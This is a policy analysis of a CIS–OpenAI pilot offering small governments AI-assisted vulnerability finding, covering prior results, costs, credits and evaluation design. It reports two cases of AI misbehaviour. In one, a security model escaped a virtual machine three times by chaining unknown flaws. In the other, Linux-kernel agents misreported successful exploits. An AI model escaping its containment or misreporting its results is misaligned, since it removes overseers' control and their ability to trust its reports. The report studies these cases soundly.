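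Neither kind of help gives the county the source code of its payroll system or makes a supplier release a patch sooner. The helper also can't approve a shutdown of the pumps. Axios noted a shortage of workers who understand the physical systems, and a software specialist from CIS or OpenAI may not ease it. Before anyone updates the pump controller, someone has to know how long the storage tank will last without the pump and how to run the pump by hand. An experienced operator can explain both to a visiting helper in a few minutes. If that operator has retired and nobody wrote the answers down, the county may need to work them out before it can safely install the update.

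## What similar work has achieved

Several teams have used OpenAI's models for much the same work as the pilot and found serious flaws in widely used software. The software's developers confirmed most of the findings they assessed, and many of the fixes have reached users. But nearly all the people involved were security specialists, and most had the source code of the software they examined. The pilot is for small teams that often have neither the expertise nor the code.

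### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each project, using OpenAI's models to look for bugs and then working with the maintainers to fix them. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers review the findings before maintainers see them.

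The first week of Patch the Planet covered 19 projects, including the Go and Python programming languages and cURL, a tool for transferring data. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the company's engineers proposed 64 changes to the projects' public code, and maintainers had already accepted 37 of them.

By the start of November, OpenAI listed 65 projects, 1,885 issues and 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches, or about 69%. If each patch fixed one issue, about 35% of the issues had a patch and about a quarter had an accepted one.

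Most of the issues outside the 35% were waiting for a patch, so the figure is not an error rate. A few days later, a Trail of Bits tracker showed 2,055 issues in 72 projects and labeled the 1,376 without a patch "reported + confirmed". But OpenAI's page describes the issues as findings that still need validation, so some may turn out to be wrong. Neither page gives the number of findings that engineers or maintainers had rejected as false, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

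According to the tracker, maintainers have accepted 472 (69%) of the 679 patches that the team had written and are still considering the other 207. The tracker shows no refused patches, perhaps because maintainers have refused none or because Trail of Bits removes refused patches from its count.

Some of the issues are not security flaws. The first week's proposals included a clearer confirmation message for the administrators of Python's package index and new features for a set of cryptography libraries. Trail of Bits suggested that its best contributions were not bug or security fixes.

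The maintainers' comments on the tracker page are enthusiastic. One wrote that the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had had a security audit the year before and countless people had scanned it with AI. Another said the patches needed only minor changes. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so comments from less satisfied maintainers may be missing.

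The models also saved the engineers time. GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a fuzzing lab for the compression library zlib. A fuzzing lab feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks it. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks. The estimate is an informed guess by a partner of OpenAI, and nobody timed an expert doing the job without the model.

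Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs is now easier than confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept. Without guidance, the AI models tended to rate every bug as critical. Threat models and severity criteria written for each project reduced false alarms considerably.

### The European reviews

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which helps protect EU institutions from attacks, reported in November on their review of 27 software projects. They used several frontier models, including some from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the software's maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them.

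This is better evidence of accuracy than the Patch the Planet totals, because the people who judged the findings were responsible for the software and had no obvious reason to overrate the models. But OpenAI's summary omits the number of findings the maintainers never assessed. If there were many, the 95% could overstate the models' accuracy, because the maintainers may have started with the most convincing findings. Reviewers at the two agencies may also have removed weak findings before sending the rest.

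By contrast, few of the public's reports to OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt connections, have led to a published vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an account from inside the project, gives the figure as 43 out of just over 400 reports in 12 months, or about one in ten. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it can be harder to prove that a bug can't be exploited than that it can.

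The two rates measure slightly different things, because a report can describe a real bug that isn't serious enough for a published entry. But the gap is so large that expert screening probably explains much of it. OpenSSL receives reports from anyone, screened or not. A county technician who runs a scan and reads the raw results may be in a similar position, but without OpenSSL's engineers to assess them.

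ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking known flaws. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the program never checked whether an account recovery link had already been used. An attacker who obtained an old link could reset the password and take over the account. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The developers have fixed all four vulnerabilities.

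This is probably the most encouraging European result for the pilot, because a county's billing website could easily contain the same mistake, and a programmer could fix it without stopping a pump or waiting for a supplier.

### CERT Polska and the MikroTik routers

The six vulnerabilities that CERT Polska found in MikroTik routers also matter to the pilot because they were in a commercial product. The team examined the compiled code that MikroTik ships, which is made for computers to run and is very hard for people to read.

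CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) describes how researchers built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines and gave OpenAI's models documentation and rules for safe testing. The models compared software versions, analyzed the code and wrote scripts to test for flaws. The models did especially well at examining what happened if a router skipped, repeated or reordered a step in a process such as logging in.

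The researchers confirmed every suspected flaw on a real MikroTik system. They ran control tests that were expected to fail, repeated the attack on a clean machine and assessed how much damage an attacker could do. CERT Polska writes that the models greatly sped up the analysis, but people still did the most laborious parts, including building the laboratory, choosing what to investigate and rejecting false conclusions.

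Two of the flaws together let an attacker without a password take full control of a router that accepted remote logins from the internet. Attackers were using this combination by September 2. CERT Polska published its findings on September 5, earlier than planned, because MikroTik's fixes were already public and people had worked out some of the flaws by comparing the old and new versions. CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

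MikroTik also notified customers through its phone app for the first time, which may have protected more small offices than the technical bulletin did. Owners who installed the fix still had to look for unfamiliar accounts and settings, because an intruder might have got in before the update.

### Firefox and Brotli

The largest discoveries came from GPT-6 Cyber, the security model OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classified all of them as high severity. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI gave Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches, and that the model also showed 30 known flaws to be more serious than previously thought.

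Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81, according to Help Net Security. Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead said the model found them even after Mozilla had used several generations of frontier models to strengthen the browser. The result is convincing because Mozilla judged the severity itself and considered the fixes good enough to send to millions of users.

The researchers also studied Brotli, an open-source data compression tool. They used GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models to develop attacks showing that a critical flaw in Brotli could let an outsider run code in affected applications.

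### The Linux kernel

In mid-October, OpenAI's researchers used the same model on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the world's cloud computing. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. AI agents first selected roughly 7% of that code, the parts that mattered most for security and that ordinary users could reach.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), other agents then found 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Over 30 hours, a third group reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines. The agents then wrote 1,169 working attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. Because many of the attacks relied on the same flaws, they covered 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

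News reports differ on what the figure 948 refers to. The Vanguard USA summarizes a CyberScoop article that refers to exploits for 948 vulnerabilities and a TechCrunch article that refers to patches for 948 "potential issues". OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* states that the company validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for all of them, so each had both a working exploit and a proposed patch. The number of potential issues was an earlier count of 2,308.

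A proposed patch does not repair a computer until it is accepted and installed. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, Linux maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948, and people were publicly discussing another 299. CyberScoop's statement that the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities is therefore wrong for Linux. By the time it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches and was still preparing others.

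OpenAI may not deserve credit for the 61 fixes. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 vulnerabilities were previously unknown, which is the total minus the 61 and the 299. OpenAI seems to have counted both groups as flaws that other people had already found. If so, the fixes show that maintainers work quickly, but not that OpenAI's reports led to them.

The agents sometimes misreported their success. In an early run they reported 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had taken control of the computer through a different flaw from the one assigned. A mistake like this could lead a county to install a patch for the wrong problem. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check, and its researchers reviewed every exploit and patch before sending it to maintainers.

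The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 vulnerabilities, which is less than the $1,495 a small town pays for a year of MS-ISAC membership. Paying the researchers who designed the system and reviewed its output was presumably expensive too, and the API cost doesn't include that.

The agents reproduced about 75% of the possible Linux bugs, compared with 19.5% of findings in OpenAI's effort to secure its own systems. The Linux findings came from one team of agents, and the kernel is easy to run in a virtual machine. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only about 3% of the findings the agents could not reproduce were due to incorrect analysis by the model. If the invented county's billing website matched the Linux rate, 15 of its 20 distinct findings would be real, instead of four. The technician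 would spend less time on false alarms but have far more to repair.

### Whether the fixes arrive

Vulnerabilities found by other companies also go unpatched for a long time. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives figures from June for a similar effort by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97, or about 6%. The share fixed under Patch the Planet is much higher, at a quarter, but the two aren't directly comparable because Patch the Planet's figures are from November and include ordinary bugs. Its practice of sending an engineer who writes patches may also be part of the reason for the difference.

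Better reports don't necessarily make the work manageable. cURL stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 because AI had produced so many poor ones. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers now struggle with the number of genuine findings instead.

Linux shows signs of catching up. On November 8, its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Few projects have as many skilled contributors as Linux, and a county's permit software certainly has fewer.

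Customers then have to install the fixes. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers in a European survey took more than three months to patch critical systems. A small American town is unlikely to be much faster than companies that specialize in IT.

### What carries over to small governments

The successful teams differed from a small county in who did the searching, what code they had and who could release a fix.

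| Work | Who looked for flaws | Code available | Who could release a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits engineers | Source code | The projects' maintainers |
| Firefox and Linux | OpenAI researchers | Source code | Mozilla and Linux maintainers |
| MikroTik routers | CERT Polska researchers | Compiled code | MikroTik |
| A county's own website | One technician, with outside help | Source code | The county |
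| A county's payroll system | One technician, with outside help | Usually none | The supplier |

The county's own website is the closest match. The models clearly can find flaws in web software, and the county can change its own code. But the county lacks someone to check the findings and the patches, as Trail of Bits' engineers do for open-source projects.

In Patch the Planet, each open-source project gets one engineer for one week. As a rough estimate, one engineer working at that rate could help about 50 pilot participants in a year. Helping all 5,618 organizations that belonged to the MS-ISAC in June would take more than 110 engineers a year. An initial group would be easy to staff, but covering the full membership would be a large undertaking even for OpenAI, unless several governments could share the same review.

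The MikroTik work shows that purchased software can be examined without its source code. But it took a national cybersecurity team and a purpose-built laboratory, and one of the models used was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialists. A county's license might also forbid reverse-engineering the software. If many participants use the same product, it would make more sense for CIS or a security company to examine it than for each county to try.

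Building the laboratory is specialist work. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, the usual way of isolating such tests, and the model succeeded three times. The third time, it escaped by combining three previously unknown flaws it had found. A small government should not have to design the isolation for a model that can do this.

Small governments can benefit from these discoveries without running any scans, because the fixes for Firefox, Linux and MikroTik routers are available to every customer, but they have to install the updates. OpenAI's researchers warned that on an outdated operating system, a skilled and well-funded attacker with an ordinary user's account should be considered able to take complete control. In a county, that account could belong to a clerk who typed a password into a fake login page. Helping participants install updates faster might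 therefore protect them more than helping them find new flaws.

The evidence is weakest for the people the pilot is mainly meant to help. OpenAI's work with water utilities after the July attacks would be the closest comparison, but the company published no count of what it found or fixed there. Trail of Bits and CERT Polska both found that the models made them faster, but their staff already knew how to recognize a false alarm. Their results can't show whether a less experienced technician would be more likely to gain more from the models, because they supply knowledge the technician lacks, or to lose time to convincing mistakes.

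European organizations raised similar doubts about smaller users when ENISA (2026) consulted them about frontier AI. They warned that more frequent patches could interrupt services more often and that small and medium-sized businesses might need extra support. They also expected AI to worsen the problem of products that suppliers no longer support. If a model finds a flaw in a county's twenty-year-old tax system and the supplier has gone out of business, there will be no patch, and the county will have to isolate the system or pay to replace it.

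## Who pays, and what happens when the credits end

The pilot's model use appears to fall under OpenAI's $1 billion commitment, but neither OpenAI nor CIS has disclosed how much of that money goes to the pilot or who pays for CIS's staff. The models should be cheap for a small government even at full price. Checking one county website would cost a few hundred dollars, by a rough estimate. People's time will probably cost more, both during and after the pilot.

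### What the $1 billion consists of

Help Net Security describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. A town can't use it to hire a technician, replace a pump controller or pay for MS-ISAC membership. OpenAI also promises training, technical support and partnerships, but its announcement is inconsistent about whether the billion covers them. One passage includes them in the total, and another assigns the whole sum to Daybreak access.

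It is also unclear whether recipients must pay part of the price. OpenAI described the credits it offered after the July water attacks as "no-cost", but calls the new access "subsidized".

OpenAI first offered the credits in the United States and in September expected to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. Recipients together would have to use about $167 million in credits a month to meet the company's six-month target, which falls in early March 2027. OpenAI has not announced an expiry date for individual recipients' credits.

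State and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest through OpenAI's online form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Applicants describe what they protect and how credits would help them fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI warns that applying does not guarantee funding, model access or a particular timeline, and tells applicants to leave out vulnerabilities and confidential details.

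OpenAI has not reported how much of the $1 billion its recipients have used. At the start of November, OpenAI's Daybreak page listed $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security, but did not specify whether that amount counts toward the $1 billion. If it does, it makes up less than 2% of the total.

### What it would cost to check one website

OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. It has separate rates for new text that a model processes (input), text the model has recently processed and can reuse (cached input), and text the model generates (output).

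Suppose the invented county's water billing website has 50,000 lines of code, or roughly 500,000 tokens. An agent works in many small steps and rereads earlier material at each one, so most of its input is cached. The token counts below are assumptions. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, which in late November listed GPT-6 Astra, one of the models available through Daybreak Blue, at $10 per million tokens of input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output.

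| Step | Input (millions of tokens) | Cached input (millions) | Output (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning all the code | 5 | 50 | 1 | $150 |
| Testing 20 findings | 4 | 40 | 1 | $130 |
| Writing and rechecking 4 fixes | 1.2 | 12 | 0.4 | $44 |
| Total | 10.2 | 102 | 2.4 | $324 |

Governments can get Blue at half price, which would reduce the bill to $162. The estimate assumes the technician uses Codex through the county's ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's rate card, Codex users pay nothing for storing cached text or for the auto-review safety checks.

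GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra for all three kinds of token, and the government discount doesn't cover Red. The same work on Red would therefore cost $648, four times the discounted price of Blue.

The token counts could easily be several times too low. OpenAI's Linux work cost about $1,280 in credits per vulnerability, and at that rate the billing website's four vulnerabilities would cost more than $5,100. But the Linux kernel is much harder to analyze than a billing website, and the $1,280 included building working attacks.

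Repeating the whole job every month would cost about $1,900 a year at the discounted price, more than a small town pays for MS-ISAC membership. Later scans should be cheaper if they examine only what has changed.

The technician's time costs more than the model. At 30 minutes each, the website's 20 findings would take ten hours. If the technician costs the county $50 an hour, that comes to $500, about three times the discounted model bill. The county may still need a programmer to read the patches.

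### What the credits are worth

A billion dollars of credits at list price probably costs OpenAI much less than that to provide. OpenAI has not published what it spends on running the models, but it is willing to sell to governments at half price for more than two years. This suggests that its cost is below half the list price, although companies sometimes accept losses to win customers.

Credits also save a government less than the list price. If they covered the $324 check of the billing website, the county would save only the $162 it would otherwise have paid. OpenAI hasn't explained how the credits and the discount combine, so a $1,000 credit could cover three such checks at list price or six at half price.

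The credits buy more tokens as prices fall. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with input and output prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's and a larger cut for cached input, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If the county could use that model through Blue, the same number of tokens would cost about $218 before the government discount.

The credits may be worth nothing to a town with nobody available to act on the results. StateScoop cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta, who manages member programs at CIS, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have a single IT or security employee, with little time to formalize its security practices.

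Small governments would also struggle to use much of the $1 billion. If each of the 5,618 organizations in the MS-ISAC in June checked ten applications at $324 each, the total would be about $18 million. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, they would use less than a fifth of the commitment. OpenAI will therefore need large users, such as banks, electricity companies and major open-source projects, to reach its target in six months. Because the target measures use rather than repairs, a wasteful scan contributes more to it than an efficient one.

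### Why the federal money is a poor comparison

The size of OpenAI's commitment does not mean that it has more than replaced the federal money. The commitment is a hundred times the roughly $10 million that the Trump administration cut from the MS-ISAC in March 2025, and about 20 times the $48.5 million a year that the whole federal agreement provided.

The federal agreement paid for analysts, network sensors and help during attacks. If a town had a sensor, an analyst could call about an intruder at any hour, even if no one in the town was looking for one. With credits, someone in the town has to start a scan, read the results and arrange the repairs. The two kinds of help would work well together, since a model could search the town's logs after the analyst called. But credits can't pay for the analyst.

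The federal money also came every year and went to a service for American state and local governments. It was about $2,600 for each of the 18,574 members, far too little for each to have its own analyst but enough for them to share a team. OpenAI's billion is for many kinds of organization in several countries, and it may be gone in six months.

### Generosity and market-building

Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the information sharing center for healthcare, welcomed the commitment. He told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidized access can help bring essential security capabilities to the "last mile" of hospitals and healthcare organizations, where the need is greatest.

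The low price of the models weakens this argument a little, because a hospital that can't afford a few hundred dollars will also have trouble paying for repairs. But even a small purchase can take months to approve, and a security officer may not be able to justify it before seeing what the tool finds. Free or cheap credits let the staff start sooner. A hospital also has far more software than one billing website, so its total bill could be much larger.

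The subsidy could also bring OpenAI many paying customers. OpenAI says about 23 million US public-sector workers are eligible for its government offer. CIS and OpenAI plan to turn the pilot's lessons into recommendations for other public bodies, so even a small group of participants could influence many later purchases, particularly because governments already trust CIS's advice.

OpenAI has offered governments a very low introductory price before. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced that federal agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). MeriTalk reported that the deal lasted a year, included 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models and was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Under its replacement, agencies pay for what they use, at half price and without the usual monthly fee of $15 per user. The new terms are still generous, but an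 agency whose employees came to rely on ChatGPT under the $1 deal now pays more as they use it more.

A county can accept the help and still make it easy to leave Daybreak later. Its findings, patches, tests and SECURITY.md file are useful without Daybreak, as long as the county saves copies outside OpenAI's systems. Instructions written for Codex and staff habits would be harder to transfer. A county that moved to another company's restricted security models might also have to go through vetting again.

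In the meantime, OpenAI can change its terms. A notice giving users about a month's warning led to the dispute over training on Daybreak Blue sessions. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that some users feared their work would train models that competed with their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company wanted the data only to prevent misuse. Users who complained got a clarification within days, but a single county would have much less influence.

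Prices can also rise. In September, OpenAI charged $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red's main model. OpenAI warned that software set to use the latest Red model would switch to each new model at that model's price. GPT-6 Cyber costs 60% more for input and a third more for output, so a switch to it could raise a participant's bill even if the participant changed no settings.

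### Rules on gifts and purchasing

Accepting a free service can still require formal approval. Minnesota law, for example, requires two-thirds of a city council or county board to approve a gift of property. Prepaid use of an AI model may not count as property, and rules differ between states, so a technician should ask the county attorney before accepting credits. Separate ethics rules may apply to an official who accepts free travel or meals at a supplier's training event.

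Most governments can make small purchases without inviting bids, and a $162 purchase would almost certainly qualify. A larger contract after the pilot might need competing offers. If the county wrote its requirements around the way Daybreak works, other suppliers would have little chance of winning. Federal rules for purchases with grant money also bar a company from competing for a contract if it drafted the specifications. A participant that expects to use a grant later should therefore write its own requirements, even if OpenAI offers to help.

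### After the subsidy

OpenAI has not published terms for pilot participants once their credits run out. The closest published terms are those of its general offer to governments, which provides half-price use until December 31, 2028. GSA lists no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment for that offer. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* describes it as "agency-funded", meaning each agency places and pays for its own order. If a county's credits ran out in March 2027, it would have almost 22 months of half-price use left.

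The discount applies to "first-party usage", which presumably means OpenAI's own products. A town that gets its scans from a security company using OpenAI's models might pay full price. Privately owned water companies, community banks and private hospitals might also pay full price, because the discount is for governments. These organizations can apply for the subsidy now, but OpenAI hasn't announced a discount for them after it ends.

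Hands-on help would cost the most to replace. At an assumed $150 an hour, a week of a security consultant's time would cost $6,000, the price of 37 discounted checks of the billing website. The government offer includes webinars and general training, but these won't help much when a county needs someone to rebuild a test copy or argue with a supplier.

A county whose budget year begins on July 1 would have to cover nearly four months of use from a budget it adopted before CIS and OpenAI announced the pilot. The amount may be small, but agents can run for days without anyone watching the cost. OpenAI offers spending controls, and the technician should set a limit before the credits run out.

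## What the pilot will report, and how it could be judged

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has promised that the pilot will produce implementation guidance, lessons learned and recommendations for other public bodies. By December 5, 2026, three months after the announcement, CIS and OpenAI had published none of these, no interim results and no list of participants. They had also not advertised a webinar about the pilot. A well-designed trial of about 40 organizations could show whether the pilot's help makes repairs much faster, but would be far too small to show whether it prevents attacks.

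### The promised publications

CIS wants its recommendations to inform the adoption of AI security tools in general. But the pilot uses only OpenAI's technology, so it can't show a county whether another company's models would work better or cost less.

CIS already offers guidance to help organizations secure the AI they use. Its *CIS Controls v8.1.2 AI Security Guidance Workbook* applies the CIS Controls to language models and agents. The pilot's guidance would presumably explain how to use AI to secure other systems, such as the billing website.

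OpenAI wants the pilot to develop a "repeatable approach". Repeatability is a weaker standard than effectiveness, because a town could repeat the same scan every month for years without fixing anything.

It is too early to conclude much from the lack of news. If the pilot lasts six months, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and began in September, it was half over in early December. But a comparable program, the Water Watch Center, has already published some basic figures. The National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin launched the center in August, and it pays security companies to monitor and advise rural water utilities. On November 20, it announced that it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 water systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have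 signed up for cyber help*). These figures show the center's reach but don't show that any utility is safer. CIS could still publish similar ones without exposing anyone.

Reports on OpenAI's earlier pilots with state governments emphasized employees' opinions of ChatGPT. Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon* states that the vast majority of employees in a 12-month Pennsylvania pilot reported positive experiences and that users saved an average of 95 minutes a day. In North Carolina, 85% of participants in a 12-week pilot at the state treasurer's department reported a positive experience, according to OpenAI Academy's *A 12-week AI pilot for faster audits and more unclaimed property returned*.

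Technicians' opinions matter, since a technician who dislikes a tool will probably stop using it. But a technician could like a model that produces convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

### What the announcements leave out

The announcements don't specify the number or names of the participants, how CIS and OpenAI choose them, how the two organizations will measure success, when CIS will publish, or whether anyone independent will evaluate the pilot.

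The number of participants matters because one unusual county could determine the pilot's result if there were only five. CIS has a good reason to withhold participants' names, since a list of weakly defended waterworks would help attackers. It could still publish the number of participants of each type and size. Without names, journalists and other governments can't ask participants how the pilot went and have to rely on CIS's and OpenAI's accounts.

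Readers also need to know how CIS and OpenAI selected participants before they can tell whether the results apply to anyone else. GAO, the federal government's audit office, raised this concern about a federal pilot involving grant recipients and contractors. The Office of Management and Budget intended to test part of that pilot on a sample of contractors that would not support conclusions about others, and it had no detailed written plan for choosing the sample. GAO found that five of the six tests in another part of the pilot had clear and measurable objectives, but only one had specific details about how its findings could apply more widely. Such details matter here too, because OpenAI hopes to eventually reach thousands of organizations.

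If CIS and OpenAI choose their measures of success after seeing the data, they could pick the ones that look best, even without meaning to. Suppose they track ten unrelated measures and the pilot has no effect on any of them. If each has a 5% chance of appearing to change significantly, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

The publication date affects how useful the results are. A county whose budget year starts on July 1 will probably decide in the spring whether to pay for Daybreak, so a report in the fall of 2027 would come too late. Announcing the date in advance also makes it harder to quietly drop a disappointing report. *10 things to know about pilot studies*, a guide for researchers, warns that important results, including findings of no effect, may never appear if researchers use early results to decide whether to continue.

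### Who volunteers, and who wants a good result

Governments that volunteer may be better prepared than the ones the pilot is meant to help. In October, Philip Stupak of the cybersecurity association ISC2 said that small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees and rely heavily on contractors, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). A utility with three such employees might spare one for training, but a utility with only one probably can't.

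StateScoop cites research in which 46% of state governments met a benchmark for mature security practices, compared with 35% of local governments. Results from a pilot with many state agencies could therefore mislead towns about what to expect.

The error could make the help look more or less effective than it would be elsewhere. Well-prepared participants can act on findings quickly, but they may also have fixed the easy problems already, leaving less room for improvement.

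CIS could reduce the problem by inviting a random sample of MS-ISAC members with budgets under $25 million. It should then report how many declined and why. If 70 out of 100 said they had no time, CIS would learn before anyone ran a scan that lack of time could limit the program's expansion.

The help given in the pilot also has to resemble what governments would get in a larger program. Innovations for Poverty Action (2025) advises evaluators to make sure that a program's participants and delivery reflect how it would work in practice. If OpenAI sent its best engineers to ten towns, the results would not apply to a thousand towns that only got a webinar.

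CIS and OpenAI both have an interest in a good result. OpenAI would gain evidence to show potential customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the subsidy lowers the cost of defense but also installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. CIS needs governments to pay for MS-ISAC membership, and a successful AI program would give them a reason to join. CIS also signed OpenAI's open letter, so it has publicly agreed that the need behind the pilot is urgent.

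CIS has reasons to be honest about failure too. Governments buy its services because they trust its advice, and they would remember if it recommended a tool that wasted their time. An outside evaluator, such as a university team, would still make a favorable report more believable, especially if it held the data and could publish without CIS's or OpenAI's approval. Outside evaluation would cost money, and the Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) says pilots will probably need to spend a larger share of their budgets on monitoring and evaluation than programs usually do.

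### Why a count of findings misleads

Even if participants reported finding thousands of vulnerabilities, that would be weak evidence that they were safer. Companies and researchers worldwide disclosed 17,060 vulnerabilities in October 2026, about four times the 4,274 disclosed in October 2025. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) attributes these figures to Randy Rose, who oversees security operations at CIS. Rose said the number rose because more people and better AI tools were looking for flaws, not because software had suddenly got worse. He estimated that attackers could not practically exploit about 90% of the disclosed vulnerabilities, which would leave about 1,700 from October 2026 that deserve serious concern.

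A participant's count could rise for similar reasons. A county that connects a better scanner or discovers a forgotten website will have more findings without being any less secure, and a county that stops scanning will have none.

Suppose one county has 200 findings, confirms 10 and fixes 2, while another has 30 findings, confirms 12 and fixes 11. The first would add far more to the total number of findings reported, even though the second has made much more progress.

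### Measures that follow the repair

Each of CIS's four stated aims for the pilot needs at least one measure. The examples below use the same invented county, which received 60 findings. Of these, 10 were real, and the county could fix 6 of those itself.

| Aim | Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster detection | Share of findings confirmed | 10 of 60, or 17% |
| Better priorities | Median days from finding to verified fix, for urgent flaws and for the rest | 12 days and 50 days |
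| Stronger hygiene | Change in CIS Controls score | From 30 to 38 of the 56 basic safeguards |
| Readiness | Staff hours per fix | 48 hours for 6 fixes, or 8 hours each |

The share of findings confirmed shows how much of the technician's time goes to false alarms and duplicates. Unlike the 95% rate in the European reviews, it should cover every finding, including unchecked ones. It doesn't measure speed, so for purchased software, CIS could add the number of days between a supplier's warning and the county's discovery that it uses the affected version.

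Repair time should be measured until someone has checked that the fix works. Jeff Maxon, the chief information technology officer of Kansas's executive branch, told legislators in November that four major suppliers had issued more than 4,000 patches in two months. He said some patches don't work because the suppliers use AI to create them, according to KMUW's *Kansas IT officials warn legislators of ongoing cybersecurity threats to state government* (2026). A county that tracked only whether patches were installed would count the faulty ones as successes.

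The median repair time also has to include flaws that remain open. Suppose a county confirms ten flaws, fixes four of them in 2, 3, 5 and 6 days, and hasn't fixed the other six after 90 days. The median for the completed repairs is 4 days, but the median for all ten flaws is more than 90 days, because over half are still open.

Staff hours should include training and time spent on false alarms, and CIS should report the outside helper's hours too. If the helper worked 60 hours on top of the county's 48, the six fixes took an average of 18 hours each. OpenAI and CIS would need that figure to work out how many people an expansion would require.

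The CIS Controls score guards against neglecting the basics in favor of code scanning. Rose argues that a relatively small set of controls can remove a significant amount of risk. But if participants rate themselves, training could lower their scores. For example, a technician might learn that a backup rated as working last year can't be restored. Someone from outside should therefore check a sample of the answers at the start and end of the pilot.

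Readiness is the hardest aim to measure. Hours per fix indicate whether a county can keep up with new flaws, but not how it would cope with an attack. A drill would test that more directly. The county could time how long it takes to restore the billing website from a backup, or to reach the water superintendent when email is down.

### A trial with 40 organizations

Good measures alone can't show what the pilot caused. Repairs might get faster because a supplier improved its updates, or because the July attacks frightened county managers into providing more staff time. A comparison group would help separate the pilot's effect from these other causes.

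Suppose CIS recruits 40 organizations, chooses 20 by lot to start immediately, and starts the other 20 three months later. CIS could draw lots separately for water systems, schools and local governments so that the early and late starters have a similar mix. If the pilot lasts six months, the late starters would still get three months of help.

An outside team first runs the same scan on all 40 organizations and gives each a list of its confirmed flaws. The early group also gets Daybreak, training and hands-on help, while the waiting group carries on as usual. If the scan finds an emergency, such as a pump controller open to the internet, the organization gets help at once and the comparison excludes that flaw.

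The outside team checks every repair without knowing which group the organization is in. It calculates the median days to a verified fix for each organization, and records 90 days if the organization has fixed fewer than half its flaws when the three months end. The comparison uses only flaws on the original lists. Otherwise the early group might look slower because it had used Daybreak to find many more flaws and had more to repair. The drawback is that the trial wouldn't test the models' ability to find flaws, only how well the help speeds up repairs, so finding flaws would need a separate measure.

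Suppose the average is 45 days in the waiting group and 25 in the early group, a difference of 20 days. Suppose also that the standard deviation, which measures how much organizations within a group differ, is 20 days. With 20 organizations in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 13 days either way, so the data would be consistent with a real benefit of 7 to 33 days. That would be good evidence that the help works, but the size of the benefit would still be uncertain.

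The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit. The next table shows its chance of finding a statistically significant difference, meaning one so large that it would appear at most 5% of the time if the help had no effect.

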